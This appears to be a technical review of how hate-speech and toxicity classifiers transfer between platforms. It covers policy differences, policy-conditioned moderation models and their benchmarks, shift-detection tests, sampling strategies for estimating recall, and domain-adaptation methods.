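Sheth and colleagues built their hate-speech system, CATCH, on the assumption that the core properties of hate are the same on every platform. That may be true of hate, but an operator needs to know whether a post breaks the platform's rules. Two platforms can agree that a post is hateful and still treat it differently.

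### Written rules and how moderators apply them

The Davidson dataset of tweets illustrates how much a platform's definition of harmful content affects what it removes. *Beyond Toxic* (Korotkova and Chung, 2023) reports that annotators labelled 5.8% of the tweets as hate speech, 77.4% as offensive language and 16.8% as neither. A platform that banned both categories would remove 83% of these tweets, while one that banned only hate speech would remove 6%. Both shares would be much lower in a random sample of tweets.

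Advertisers have another standard, brand safety, which covers content they don't want their advertisements to appear beside. Korotkova and Chung trained a small language model on each of three toxicity datasets and tested it on 37,352 video captions labelled for brand safety. F1 was between 0.14 and 0.25, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 on a general toxicity dataset. Flagging every caption would have scored about 0.30. Brand safety also covers subjects such as crime and illegal drugs, but these extra subjects explain only part of the drop. When Korotkova and Chung counted only hate speech and obscenity as harmful, F1 was still at most 0.28.

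A platform can also disagree with its own earlier labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a collection of 50,000 social-media notes, 10,000 of which get a new label when the policy changes. The researchers built the collection to study such changes, so an ordinary policy update may affect a much smaller share.

Standards also vary within a platform. Reddit communities, for example, set their own rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) uses a dataset called PluRule, which pairs a comment that broke a named rule of its community with another from the same discussion that did not. Crossmod, a tool for Reddit moderators, uses decisions from other communities to help those with few examples of their own, which can work only as far as the communities share norms.

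Moderators' decisions may also differ from what an outsider would expect from the published rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, checked 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had marked as violations and judged 16% of them safe. They also checked the 1,000 unmarked posts that most resembled these and judged 35% of them unsafe. Some of the disagreements are probably moderators' mistakes and others may reflect unwritten norms, and a classifier trained on Bluesky's decisions would learn both.

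### Words that depend on the speaker

A slur can be hostile from one speaker and friendly from another, because members of the group it targets may reclaim it as a greeting or a joke among themselves. Two platforms can therefore both ban slurs used as attacks, while the same text is far more likely to break that rule on one platform than on the other.

Suppose posts containing a certain slur are attacks 2% of the time when members of the targeted group write them and 80% of the time when outsiders do. On a platform where outsiders write 90% of these posts, about 72% are attacks. On a platform where members of the group write 90% of them, about 10% are attacks. A classifier that uses only the text cannot give the right probability on both platforms.

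Adding the speaker's identity as a feature would turn this concept shift into a covariate shift, because the probability that a word is an attack, given who says it, is the same on both platforms. But platforms often do not know which groups their users belong to, and inferring this would raise privacy problems.

Mazzoni and Failla note in their review of earlier work that classifiers can inherit annotators' biases and give disproportionate scores to dialect and to language about identity. A classifier could easily learn such a bias from the Davidson dataset. Bose and colleagues list the most frequent words in its abusive tweets, and these include a form of the n-word that many Black Americans use with one another. The list does not show how many of the tweets containing the word were hostile, but a classifier trained on them may treat it as a sign of abuse regardless of who writes it.

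### Disagreements that come from the dataset

Some apparent disagreements between platforms exist only in the training data. In the Waseem dataset, the frequent words in abusive tweets include "#mkr", the hashtag of the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. The hashtag is not abusive, but a classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat it as a sign of abuse.

The way researchers search for posts can create such a link. Among posts that contain a given word,

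odds of abuse in the dataset = odds of abuse on the platform × (share of abusive posts collected ÷ share of benign posts collected)

Suppose 1% of the posts with a show's hashtag are abusive. Researchers collect posts by searching for insults, which appear in half of the abusive posts and 1% of the benign ones. In their dataset, 34% of the posts with the hashtag are abusive. The search doesn't change the label of any post, so it wouldn't mislead a classifier that weighed all the words correctly, but a classifier that relied on the hashtag alone would flag harmless posts by fans of the show.

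Datasets can contradict each other when their annotators follow different instructions. Korotkova and Chung describe a post that uses a swear word to say how much its writer loves a television show. The post is benign in the Surge dataset, whose annotators marked comments that they personally found toxic. In another dataset, SOLID, posts count as offensive if they contain inappropriate language, so the same post would probably be labelled offensive. A classifier trained on both datasets cannot fit both labels.

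Bose and colleagues' experiments show that these effects can be large even within Twitter. HateBERT had a macro F1 of 93.8 on Davidson when they trained it on other Davidson tweets, but at most 63.8 when they trained it on either of the other two datasets. Differences in topics and base rates may explain part of the drop. An operator who trains a classifier on a public dataset could therefore blame the change of platform for errors the classifier would also have made on the platform the dataset came from.

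### Models that take the policy as input

A conventional classifier estimates the probability of harm from a post's features alone, P(Y | X). A policy-conditioned model also takes the platform's policy as input, so it estimates P(Y | X, policy). In the example of the banned insult, the operator of the target platform would delete the ban from the policy. This would change the correct answer for the 1,000 disputed posts, and the model would not need retraining.

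One such model is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, in versions of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content, then outputs a conclusion and its reasoning. OpenAI recommends it particularly for new kinds of harm, subtle cases and platforms with too few examples to train a classifier.

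Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller alternative, CoPE, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Given a policy and a post, it outputs a single 0 or 1, with no explanation.

The researchers wanted to stop CoPE from relying on a general sense of what is offensive, so they trained it on data in which the same post appears several times with different policies. The label depends on the policy, so the same post can have conflicting labels. For instance, one hate-speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The model can fit all these labels only by using the text of each policy.

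This method requires policies that different readers would apply the same way. To write them, the researchers had a language model reword each draft while keeping its meaning. They then used an automated tool to label posts under both versions, reviewed the posts whose labels differed and rewrote unclear passages. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Finally, they made stricter and looser versions of each policy, and for some subjects also changed small details, such as whether a particular group was protected.

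The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for CoPE, for GPT-4o from 2024 given the same policies, and for two classifiers with fixed definitions of harm.

| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own data | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
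| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE's advantage over the fixed classifiers nearly disappears on Ethos, the only dataset in the table from outside the project. For their own tests, the researchers used policies and posts held back from training, but these policies were variations on the training ones. They also report only one overall score per subject, which does not show how often CoPE changed its decision on a post when the policy changed.

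### Does changing the policy change the decision?

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *PolicyShiftGuard*, using images rather than text. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. Almost every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical site might allow nudity in an educational picture that a family site would ban.

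The researchers reported F1 and a policy-shift score, which gives credit only if a model correctly handles a change of policy for the same image. The table shows both scores, from 0 to 100, and the time per decision.

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
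| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never followed a change of policy, so F1 alone can be badly misleading about whether a model uses the policy.

Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pairs in which one policy bans an image and another allows it. They penalised the model unless its score for "unsafe" was sufficiently higher under the ban. Its lead is smaller on policies held back from training. It was right 70% of the time on these, compared with 78% for Gemini, but it still had the higher policy-shift score.

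In *GMP*, the closest test to the banned-insult example, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) judged 2,000 texts under four invented sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews ban all insults, while those for esports chat ban insults about gender but allow general ones. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permit them.

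Another explanation is that the esports rules ban fewer things, so violations are probably rarer. A model with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 73% if a quarter of the texts are violations and 52% if 12% are. The reported drop could therefore occur even if the model classified texts equally well under both sets of rules. False positive rates for each set would help distinguish the two explanations.

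Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how often a new policy changes a model's original decision. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to decide whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets without being given a policy. They then gave the models either a permissive policy, which banned only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, or a strict one, which banned all offensive language.

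Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 51% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the strict policy, they reversed 48% and 58% of their decisions to allow a tweet. Barreto and colleagues interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance to the new policy, but many of those decisions were probably correct. For the strict policy, their scoring assumed that a model should remove every tweet it had originally allowed. Llama had originally allowed 127 tweets, and 99 of them were neither hateful nor offensive.

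Training Llama on 1,500 examples labelled under the strict policy seems to have worked better than the overall figure suggests. The trained model reversed only 21% of all decisions, but it reversed 75% of those on hateful tweets and 79% of those on offensive ones. It reversed only 5% of those on the harmless tweets that the policy did not ban.

### Long policies and exceptions

Real policies contain many rules that a model has to apply together. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models were given several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in its thinking mode. These figures understate accuracy on any single policy. For example,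 if errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right for only 47% of texts.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of exceptions from that of long policies. Models had to list every rule broken in a conversation between a user and a chatbot. At the first level, about 16 rules applied independently. The second level added exceptions and extra conditions, and the third restated such policies in invented terms. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model got the whole list right.

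| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Checking one rule at a time raised the safeguard model's score on exceptions from 2% to 42%, but the researchers also selected the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, which an operator would have to do in advance. The method needs a separate decision for each rule, and the policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules. Producing a perfect list is harder than deciding whether to remove a post, and stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5.

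Some models matched keywords without accounting for who was making a claim or whether the speaker rejected it. A moderation model with this weakness might remove a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Models also applied exceptions when one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply.

Longer reasoning does not reliably solve these problems. In *GMP*, switching on thinking mode raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports mixed results for one model under different custom policies. Reasoning raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film.

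### A comparison with a working moderation system

Majumdar and colleagues gave language models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's system. The test included 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 2.7% of which human annotators judged unsafe. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, with 55% precision and 67% recall. Bluesky's system had an F1 of 0.22. Its flags were all correct, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. With fewer than 30 unsafe posts in the sample, a few different decisions would noticeably change these scores.

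Models given only short definitions of each category flagged far more posts than people did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Models trained on a fixed list of harms adapted poorly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its own definitions and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it was built from, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Extra safety training can therefore make a model less useful to a platform with different rules.

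Running such a model on every post can be expensive. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 cost about $49 for the benchmark's 4,000 posts, or 1.2 cents each. At that price, classifying the 1.14 billion posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with an F1 of 0.52, processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute. More than 50 copies would have to run constantly to keep up with Bluesky's average flow of posts. CoPE costs much less to run, taking less than 0.2 seconds per post on a single data-centre graphics processor.

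To save compute, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal policy model examines. Those classifiers have to suit the platform too. A classifier from a platform that allows the insult may never pass on posts containing it, and the policy model can't correct that. OpenAI also finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform with that many good labels may not need a policy-conditioned model.

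### What a written policy leaves out

Operators may not have written down all the rules their moderators follow, or may not publish them. Bluesky does not disclose its moderators' detailed instructions, so Majumdar and colleagues used those of Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. An outside developer adapting a model to a platform would have the same problem.

Even a detailed policy can support more than one decision. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts on which the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed despite having the same policy. Two of the researchers independently chose the better decision for each post, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one model labelled a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision in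 only 40% of cases. A more accurate model will not resolve these disagreements if people cannot agree on what the policy requires.

CoPE's training method avoids many such cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules that depend on a writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because readers would need information beyond the post to apply them. A rule that permits reclaimed slurs often requires that information. The model would also need to know who is speaking to whom, which the operator would have to supply separately.

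Past moderation decisions can convey some unwritten norms. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, which take text and instructions but return only a choice or a score. Adding similar past cases to the full written rules generally helped Jev identify which rule a post had broken. Laya benefited less consistently, and the extra cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

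The choice of examples also matters. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving Gemini 3.5 typical violations from each category worked almost as well as giving it the full policy, with an F1 of 0.59. Violations that closely resembled the post under review worked much worse, because models then flagged too many posts. This is possibly because the similar examples were all violations, while the safe examples came from a separate, fixed set. A model reviewing a joke would have been given similar banned jokes, but no acceptable jokes chosen for their similarity. Adding examples also nearly tripled the cost of each Gemini 3.5 decision.

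*Case as Judge* proposes replacing the written policy with a library of past cases. For each new post, the system finds similar cases and decides by a vote of their labels. Moderators can change its decisions by editing the library, without retraining the model. But a new platform has few past cases of its own, and cases borrowed from another platform would reflect that platform's norms.

None of these methods solves the problem of account behaviour. A policy can ban covert influence operations and define them precisely, but an operator cannot tell from the definition whether the accounts that run them post more or less than ordinary members. For the Russian accounts, that depended on the platform.

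## How can an operator tell whether a transferred classifier works, and what do local labels add?

Unlabelled posts can show that two platforms differ, and sometimes that a change in the base rate of harmful posts can't fully explain the difference. An operator needs labels from the target platform to find out how many harmful posts the classifier misses there, or whether a feature's association with harm has reversed. Unlabelled posts cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to run tests on them before paying for labels.

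### Comparing the features

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the shares of source and target posts below each possible value and takes the largest gap. An operator can also train a classifier to guess which platform a post came from. If it does better than chance on posts it wasn't trained on, the platforms differ in some feature or combination of features.

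These tests are worth running both before and after normalisation. Quantile normalisation gives every feature the same distribution on both platforms, so tests of single features will then show no difference, whatever the labels are. A classifier trained to guess the platform can still detect differences in how features combine. Z-scoring matches only each feature's mean and spread. In the earlier example, where 50% of source posts and 2% of target posts are harmful, the largest gap between the z-scored distributions is still about 14 percentage points.

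*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on two image collections altered with noise, rotations and missing classes. The most sensitive method compared the original classifier's scores instead of the raw pixels. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 target images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier that guessed where each image came from detected 21% and 67%. Changes in class proportions alone were harder to detect. When the researchers removed images of one class, the most sensitive method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

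With enough data, these tests also detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference didn't seem to harm the classifier.

To tell which differences between platforms hurt the classifier, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the platform-guessing classifier most confidently assigns to the target. If the original classifier does badly on those items, the transfer may be failing. This check requires few labels, but it can't detect a difference in the platforms' rules. If both platforms contain the same insults and only one bans them, posts with insults don't look any more typical of the target, so the check doesn't favour them for labelling.

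### Can a base-rate change explain the scores?

Comparing flag rates between platforms is even simpler. Under pure label shift, the classifier's outputs are distributed differently on the target platform only if the base rate has changed, so Lipton and colleagues detect such a change with a two-sample test on the outputs. They note that covariate shift and concept shift can also trigger the test, so a positive result does not identify the cause.

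Similar flag rates are less reassuring after normalisation, which tends to produce them.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, describe a test of whether a base-rate change alone can explain the target's scores. If it can, there must be some base rate p for which

distribution of target scores = p × distribution of harmful source scores + (1 − p) × distribution of benign source scores

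The test finds the base rate p that gives the closest match, then uses simulations to check whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. It needs scores rather than just flags, because any flag rate between the source's false positive rate (2.3% in the example) and its recall (97.7%) would fit some base rate.

The table applies these tests to four situations from earlier sections, using raw features and assuming plenty of unlabelled posts.

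| What differs on the target | Do the features differ? | Share flagged, source and target | Base rate that fits the target's scores | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Yes | 50%, 4% | 2% | 2% |
| The base rate, and benign posts score 0.36 higher | Yes | 50%, 7% | None | 2% |
| The base rate, and harmful and benign posts swap scores | Yes | 50%, 96% | 98% | 2% |
| The target allows an insult that the source bans | No | 12%, 12% | 12% | 2% |

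When benign posts score 0.36 higher, even the best-fitting base rate leaves a gap of almost 9 percentage points, which an operator could detect with a few thousand posts. When the scores swap, a base rate of 98% fits perfectly. Vaz and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot, in which both classes on the target look like the source's harmful class. An operator who knows that most posts are benign would reject the 98% estimate, but would have no such clue in the case of the insult.

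Wu and Resnick suggest another check, which requires two independent classifiers and labelled posts from the source platform. The operator estimates the target platform's base rate with each classifier, once assuming label shift and once assuming that a given score implies the same probability of harm as on the source platform. If the two classifiers' estimates agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible.

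### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy on the target directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several, including importance weighting, which gives a labelled source post more weight if posts like it are more common on the target. The classifier's accuracy on the weighted posts serves as the estimate of its accuracy on the target. According to the paper, such methods commonly assume that P(Y | X) is the same on the source and the target.

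That assumption is wrong in the banned-insult example. The features have the same distribution on both platforms, so every source post gets a weight of 1. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source therefore has an estimated accuracy of 100% on the target, but it actually misclassifies 10% of the posts there.

Newer methods still have this limitation. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates accuracy without target labels, but only for image classifiers under covariate shift.

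### What 500 random labels can show

An operator can measure precision fairly easily by labelling a random sample of flagged posts. With 200 labels, the estimate will usually be within 7 percentage points of the truth. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed posts are scattered among all the posts the classifier did not flag.

Suppose 2% of posts are harmful and the operator labels 500 at random. About 10 will be harmful. If the classifier flagged 8 of those 10, estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the classifier could be missing anywhere from about 6% to 51% of harmful posts.

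Halving the width of such an interval takes roughly four times as many harmful examples. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves a similar rule for the related problem of setting a separate score threshold for each class, and adds that finding examples of a rare class takes extra labelling. At a base rate of 2%, finding each harmful example means labelling about 50 randomly chosen items.

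Overall accuracy is easier to estimate but can be high even when recall is poor. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and applied it to news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall.

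They also calculate how many randomly sampled posts an operator must label to estimate the share of harmful posts among those left up, to within 20% of its true value. The operator needs about 9,500 labels if the share is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

### Sampling by score band

An operator can learn more from the same number of labels by grouping posts into score bands, labelling some from each band and weighting each band's results by its size. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 2,000 of them harmful, and the operator again labels 500.

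| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Found harmful | Posts per label | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Low | 90,000 | 250 | 0 | 360 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 80%, as before, but the 95% interval is now roughly 70% to 90%. A random sample would need about 3,100 labels to give an equally narrow interval.

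The interval is narrow only if the low band contains almost no harmful posts, and 250 labels cannot establish that. Even if none of the 250 is harmful, the band could contain about 1,000 harmful posts, and recall would then be only 53%. This is a serious concern for a transferred classifier because a reversed feature could give many harmful posts low scores. Sampling by score band would still give an unbiased estimate in that case, but a much less precise one.

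The best way to divide the labels is to give each band a share proportional to the number of posts in it times the standard deviation of their labels. Bands where nearly every post has the same label need relatively few. The operator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample from every band. They also found that bands with equal numbers of posts worked better than bands of equal width.

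In their experiments on news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They then searched six Reddit communities for personal attacks that moderators had left up, using a model trained on a seventh community to sort the comments. By their calculations, this reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%, for example from 1,401 to 1,033 in r/politics. A classifier can therefore help choose which posts to label even where it is not accurate enough to moderate them. The savings are smaller than in the example above, where every harmful post was in the top tenth of scores.

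*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger benefit for a classifier that finds discussions of wages. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the classifier's recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Discussions of wages were concentrated at the highest scores, much as harm is in the example.

Importance sampling gives each post its own chance of selection instead of grouping posts into bands. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes it as generally the more effective method. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that the ideal selection chances for estimating F1 depend on F1 itself, which the operator doesn't yet know. The operator could approximate the ideal chances from the classifier's probabilities, but those probabilities are often inaccurate for rare categories.

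Existing labels may not come from a random sample, for example if some posts were labelled because users reported them. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a few labels with a model's predictions for many unlabelled items, and covers cases where some items were more likely than others to be labelled. It estimates each item's chance of being labelled from the item's features, so it would suit user reports only if those features captured what makes people report a post.

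### Which properties stayed the same?

Local labels can also show what kind of shift has occurred, and therefore which correction to use. Wu and Resnick call their two-step approach Calibrate-Extrapolate. In the first step, researchers label posts from every score band and fit a calibration curve, which gives the probability that a post with a given score is harmful. Together with the number of posts at each score, the curve determines the base rate and the distributions of scores among harmful and benign posts.

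In the second step, researchers score a new, unlabelled collection and assume that either the calibration curve or the two class-conditional distributions have stayed the same. Even if the platforms differ only by covariate shift, the calibration curve can change, because a score of 0.5 might mostly go to veiled insults on one platform and to friendly swearing on another.

If the probabilities on a calibration curve range from 20% to 60%, assuming that the curve still holds limits the estimated base rate to that range. Assuming instead that the class-conditional distributions are unchanged exaggerates changes in the scores, and can produce estimates of 0% or 100%. In one simulation, the base rate rose from 20% to 60% while the class-conditional distributions stayed fixed. Researchers who wrongly assumed that the calibration curve still held would have estimated 24% with a weak classifier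 and 53% with a strong one.

Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.9% of news comments on YouTube in 2022 were toxic, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. They used comments on the same news stories from each platform, so differences in the stories discussed should not explain the gaps. They extrapolated only over time within each platform, and the calibration curves differed between the three.

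An operator can test whether a classifier's calibration curve or its class-conditional score distributions carry over to a new platform by labelling a sample there and comparing both with the source platform's. If the operator chose the sample by score band, the class-conditional distributions need reweighting, because oversampling high scores distorts them. Random selection within each band leaves the calibration curve undistorted, so it needs no reweighting.

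Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, provide formal tests that work on all the features instead of a single score. They measure each change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and use the fact that

total change = change in P(X) + change in P(Y | X) = change in P(Y) + change in P(X | Y)

Training a classifier to predict the platform from each post's features and label together gives an estimate of the total change. A second classifier that uses only the features gives the change in P(X). Subtracting this from the total leaves the change in P(Y | X). For the banned insult, the features alone don't help predict the platform, but the features and label together do, so the entire change is in P(Y | X).

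A measured change of zero in P(X | Y) points to label shift, and a measured change of zero in P(Y | X) points to covariate shift. The test for P(Y | X) is less reliable than the others because it depends on a fitted model of how Y relates to X, and a poor model can cause false alarms. Any of the tests can miss a real change when there are few harmful examples.

### Resetting the threshold and recalibrating

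Resetting the threshold needs the fewest labels because it changes only one number. By labelling 100 random posts above a proposed threshold, an operator can estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points. This is worth doing even if the ranking is good. The timing classifier ranked Twitter accounts well, but at a threshold chosen on Reddit it flagged 99% of the ordinary ones.

A few labels can also improve the base-rate estimate used to set a new threshold. Vaz and colleagues combined a label-free estimate with the share of positives among 10 to 50 labelled target items. When the two estimates were about equally accurate, combining them reduced the error by about 30%. But at least 10% of the items in these tests were positive. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 50 posts would usually contain one harmful post or none, so it would add little to the estimate.

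Recalibration usually fits two numbers, a and c, in

log odds of harm = a × score + c

If only the base rate has changed and the scores are already log odds, the correct a is 1 and only c needs to change, by the same amount as in the earlier correction of the odds. If harmful posts now score lower than benign ones, the fitted a is negative, so recalibration also reveals the reversal. Isotonic regression, a common alternative, cannot correct a reversal because it requires the probability of harm to rise with the score.

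Wu and Resnick based their calibration curves on the about 1,150 labelled comments per platform mentioned earlier, each judged by five people. They chose more comments from the score ranges where labels would be most informative, which made the curves more precise than a random sample of the same size would have.

### Checking each feature's direction

An operator needs more labels to check a feature that is weakly related to harm. The posting volume of Russian accounts on Reddit had an AUC of 0.125, a reversal so strong that about 10 harmful and 10 benign accounts would usually be enough to show it. A feature with an AUC of 0.4 would need about 130 of each. If 2% of accounts are harmful, finding 130 harmful ones by random sampling means labelling about 6,500 accounts.

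Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 60 features and the usual 5% significance level, about three would appear related to harm by chance even if none were. The Weibo researchers limited this risk by requiring a minimum improvement before flipping a feature. Their 280 labels were far more informative than labels for 280 randomly chosen users would have been, because half the users they labelled were depressed.

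### Shared and local copies of each feature

Instead of choosing a direction for each feature, a developer can retrain the classifier on both platforms' labels. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, first presented in 2007, proposes giving the classifier three copies of every feature. One is shared, one is for the source and one is for the target. If x is a post's list of features, the classifier receives

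source post: (x, x, 0)

target post: (x, 0, x)

*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes a feature's weight on each platform as the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to that platform, either source or target. Training penalises large weights of all three kinds, so the classifier uses the shared weight when a feature predicts harmful content in the same way on both platforms, and the separate weights when it doesn't. For posting volume, it could learn a shared weight near 0, a source weight of +1 and a target weight of −1.

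The method also works with normalised features. With a simple linear classifier, normalising them takes only a few lines of code.

Daumé tested the method on language tasks such as identifying parts of speech. With newspaper text as the source and medical abstracts as the target, the error rate was 12.0% with source labels alone, 4.2% with target labels alone and 3.6% with the copies. But on eight sections of a collection of American English texts, the copies did worse than pooling all the data. In all eight, a classifier trained only on source data beat one trained only on target data. Daumé suggests that the texts were so similar that separate weights were unnecessary.

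### When source data make the classifier worse

In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) tried Daumé's method on nine abusive-language datasets, using a linear classifier based on word counts. The table shows F1 on five of them and omits the four Wikipedia datasets, which share many of the same comments.

| Target collection | Local training posts | Local labels only | Best result from another collection alone | Local labels plus another collection, with copies |
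|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kol, newspaper comments | 730 | 0.816 | 0.697 | 0.605 to 0.775 |
| Gao, Fox News comments | 1,069 | 0.493 | 0.423 | 0.415 to 0.534 |
| Was2, tweets | 4,836 | 0.680 | 0.421 | 0.661 to 0.730 |
| Was1, tweets | 11,835 | 0.739 | 0.484 | 0.743 to 0.755 |
| TRAC, social media posts | 11,999 | 0.548 | 0.475 | 0.548 to 0.575 |

Classifiers trained only on local labels beat those trained on any other single collection, even when the local collection was tiny. On Gao, a classifier trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments scored 0.132, while one trained on about a thousand local comments scored 0.493. These classifiers only count words, and newer language models lose less performance when they move between collections.

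Adding source data with copies gave a statistically significant improvement for six of the nine collections, with at least one choice of source. Most of the gains were small, and with eight possible sources for each collection, a few would look significant by chance.

On Kol, all eight sources made the classifier worse. Karan and Šnajder suggest that this may be because the collection is small or because a high share of its comments, 63%, are abusive. At that share, flagging every comment would give an F1 of about 0.77. The local classifier scored only slightly higher, and seven of the eight sources lowered its F1 below that level.

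Training from scratch usually needs the most labels, but Kol and Gao show that there is no fixed minimum. In *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection*, Hangya and Fraser (2023) address scarce labels by first training a model on several existing abuse datasets and then adapting it with a few target examples. They report that this improves predictions even for categories that appear only in the target dataset.

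An operator can find out whether the source data help by setting aside some local labels and using them to compare four classifiers: one trained on source data alone, one on local data alone, one on both pooled, and one on both with copies. If the one trained on local data alone performs best, the operator should drop the source data.
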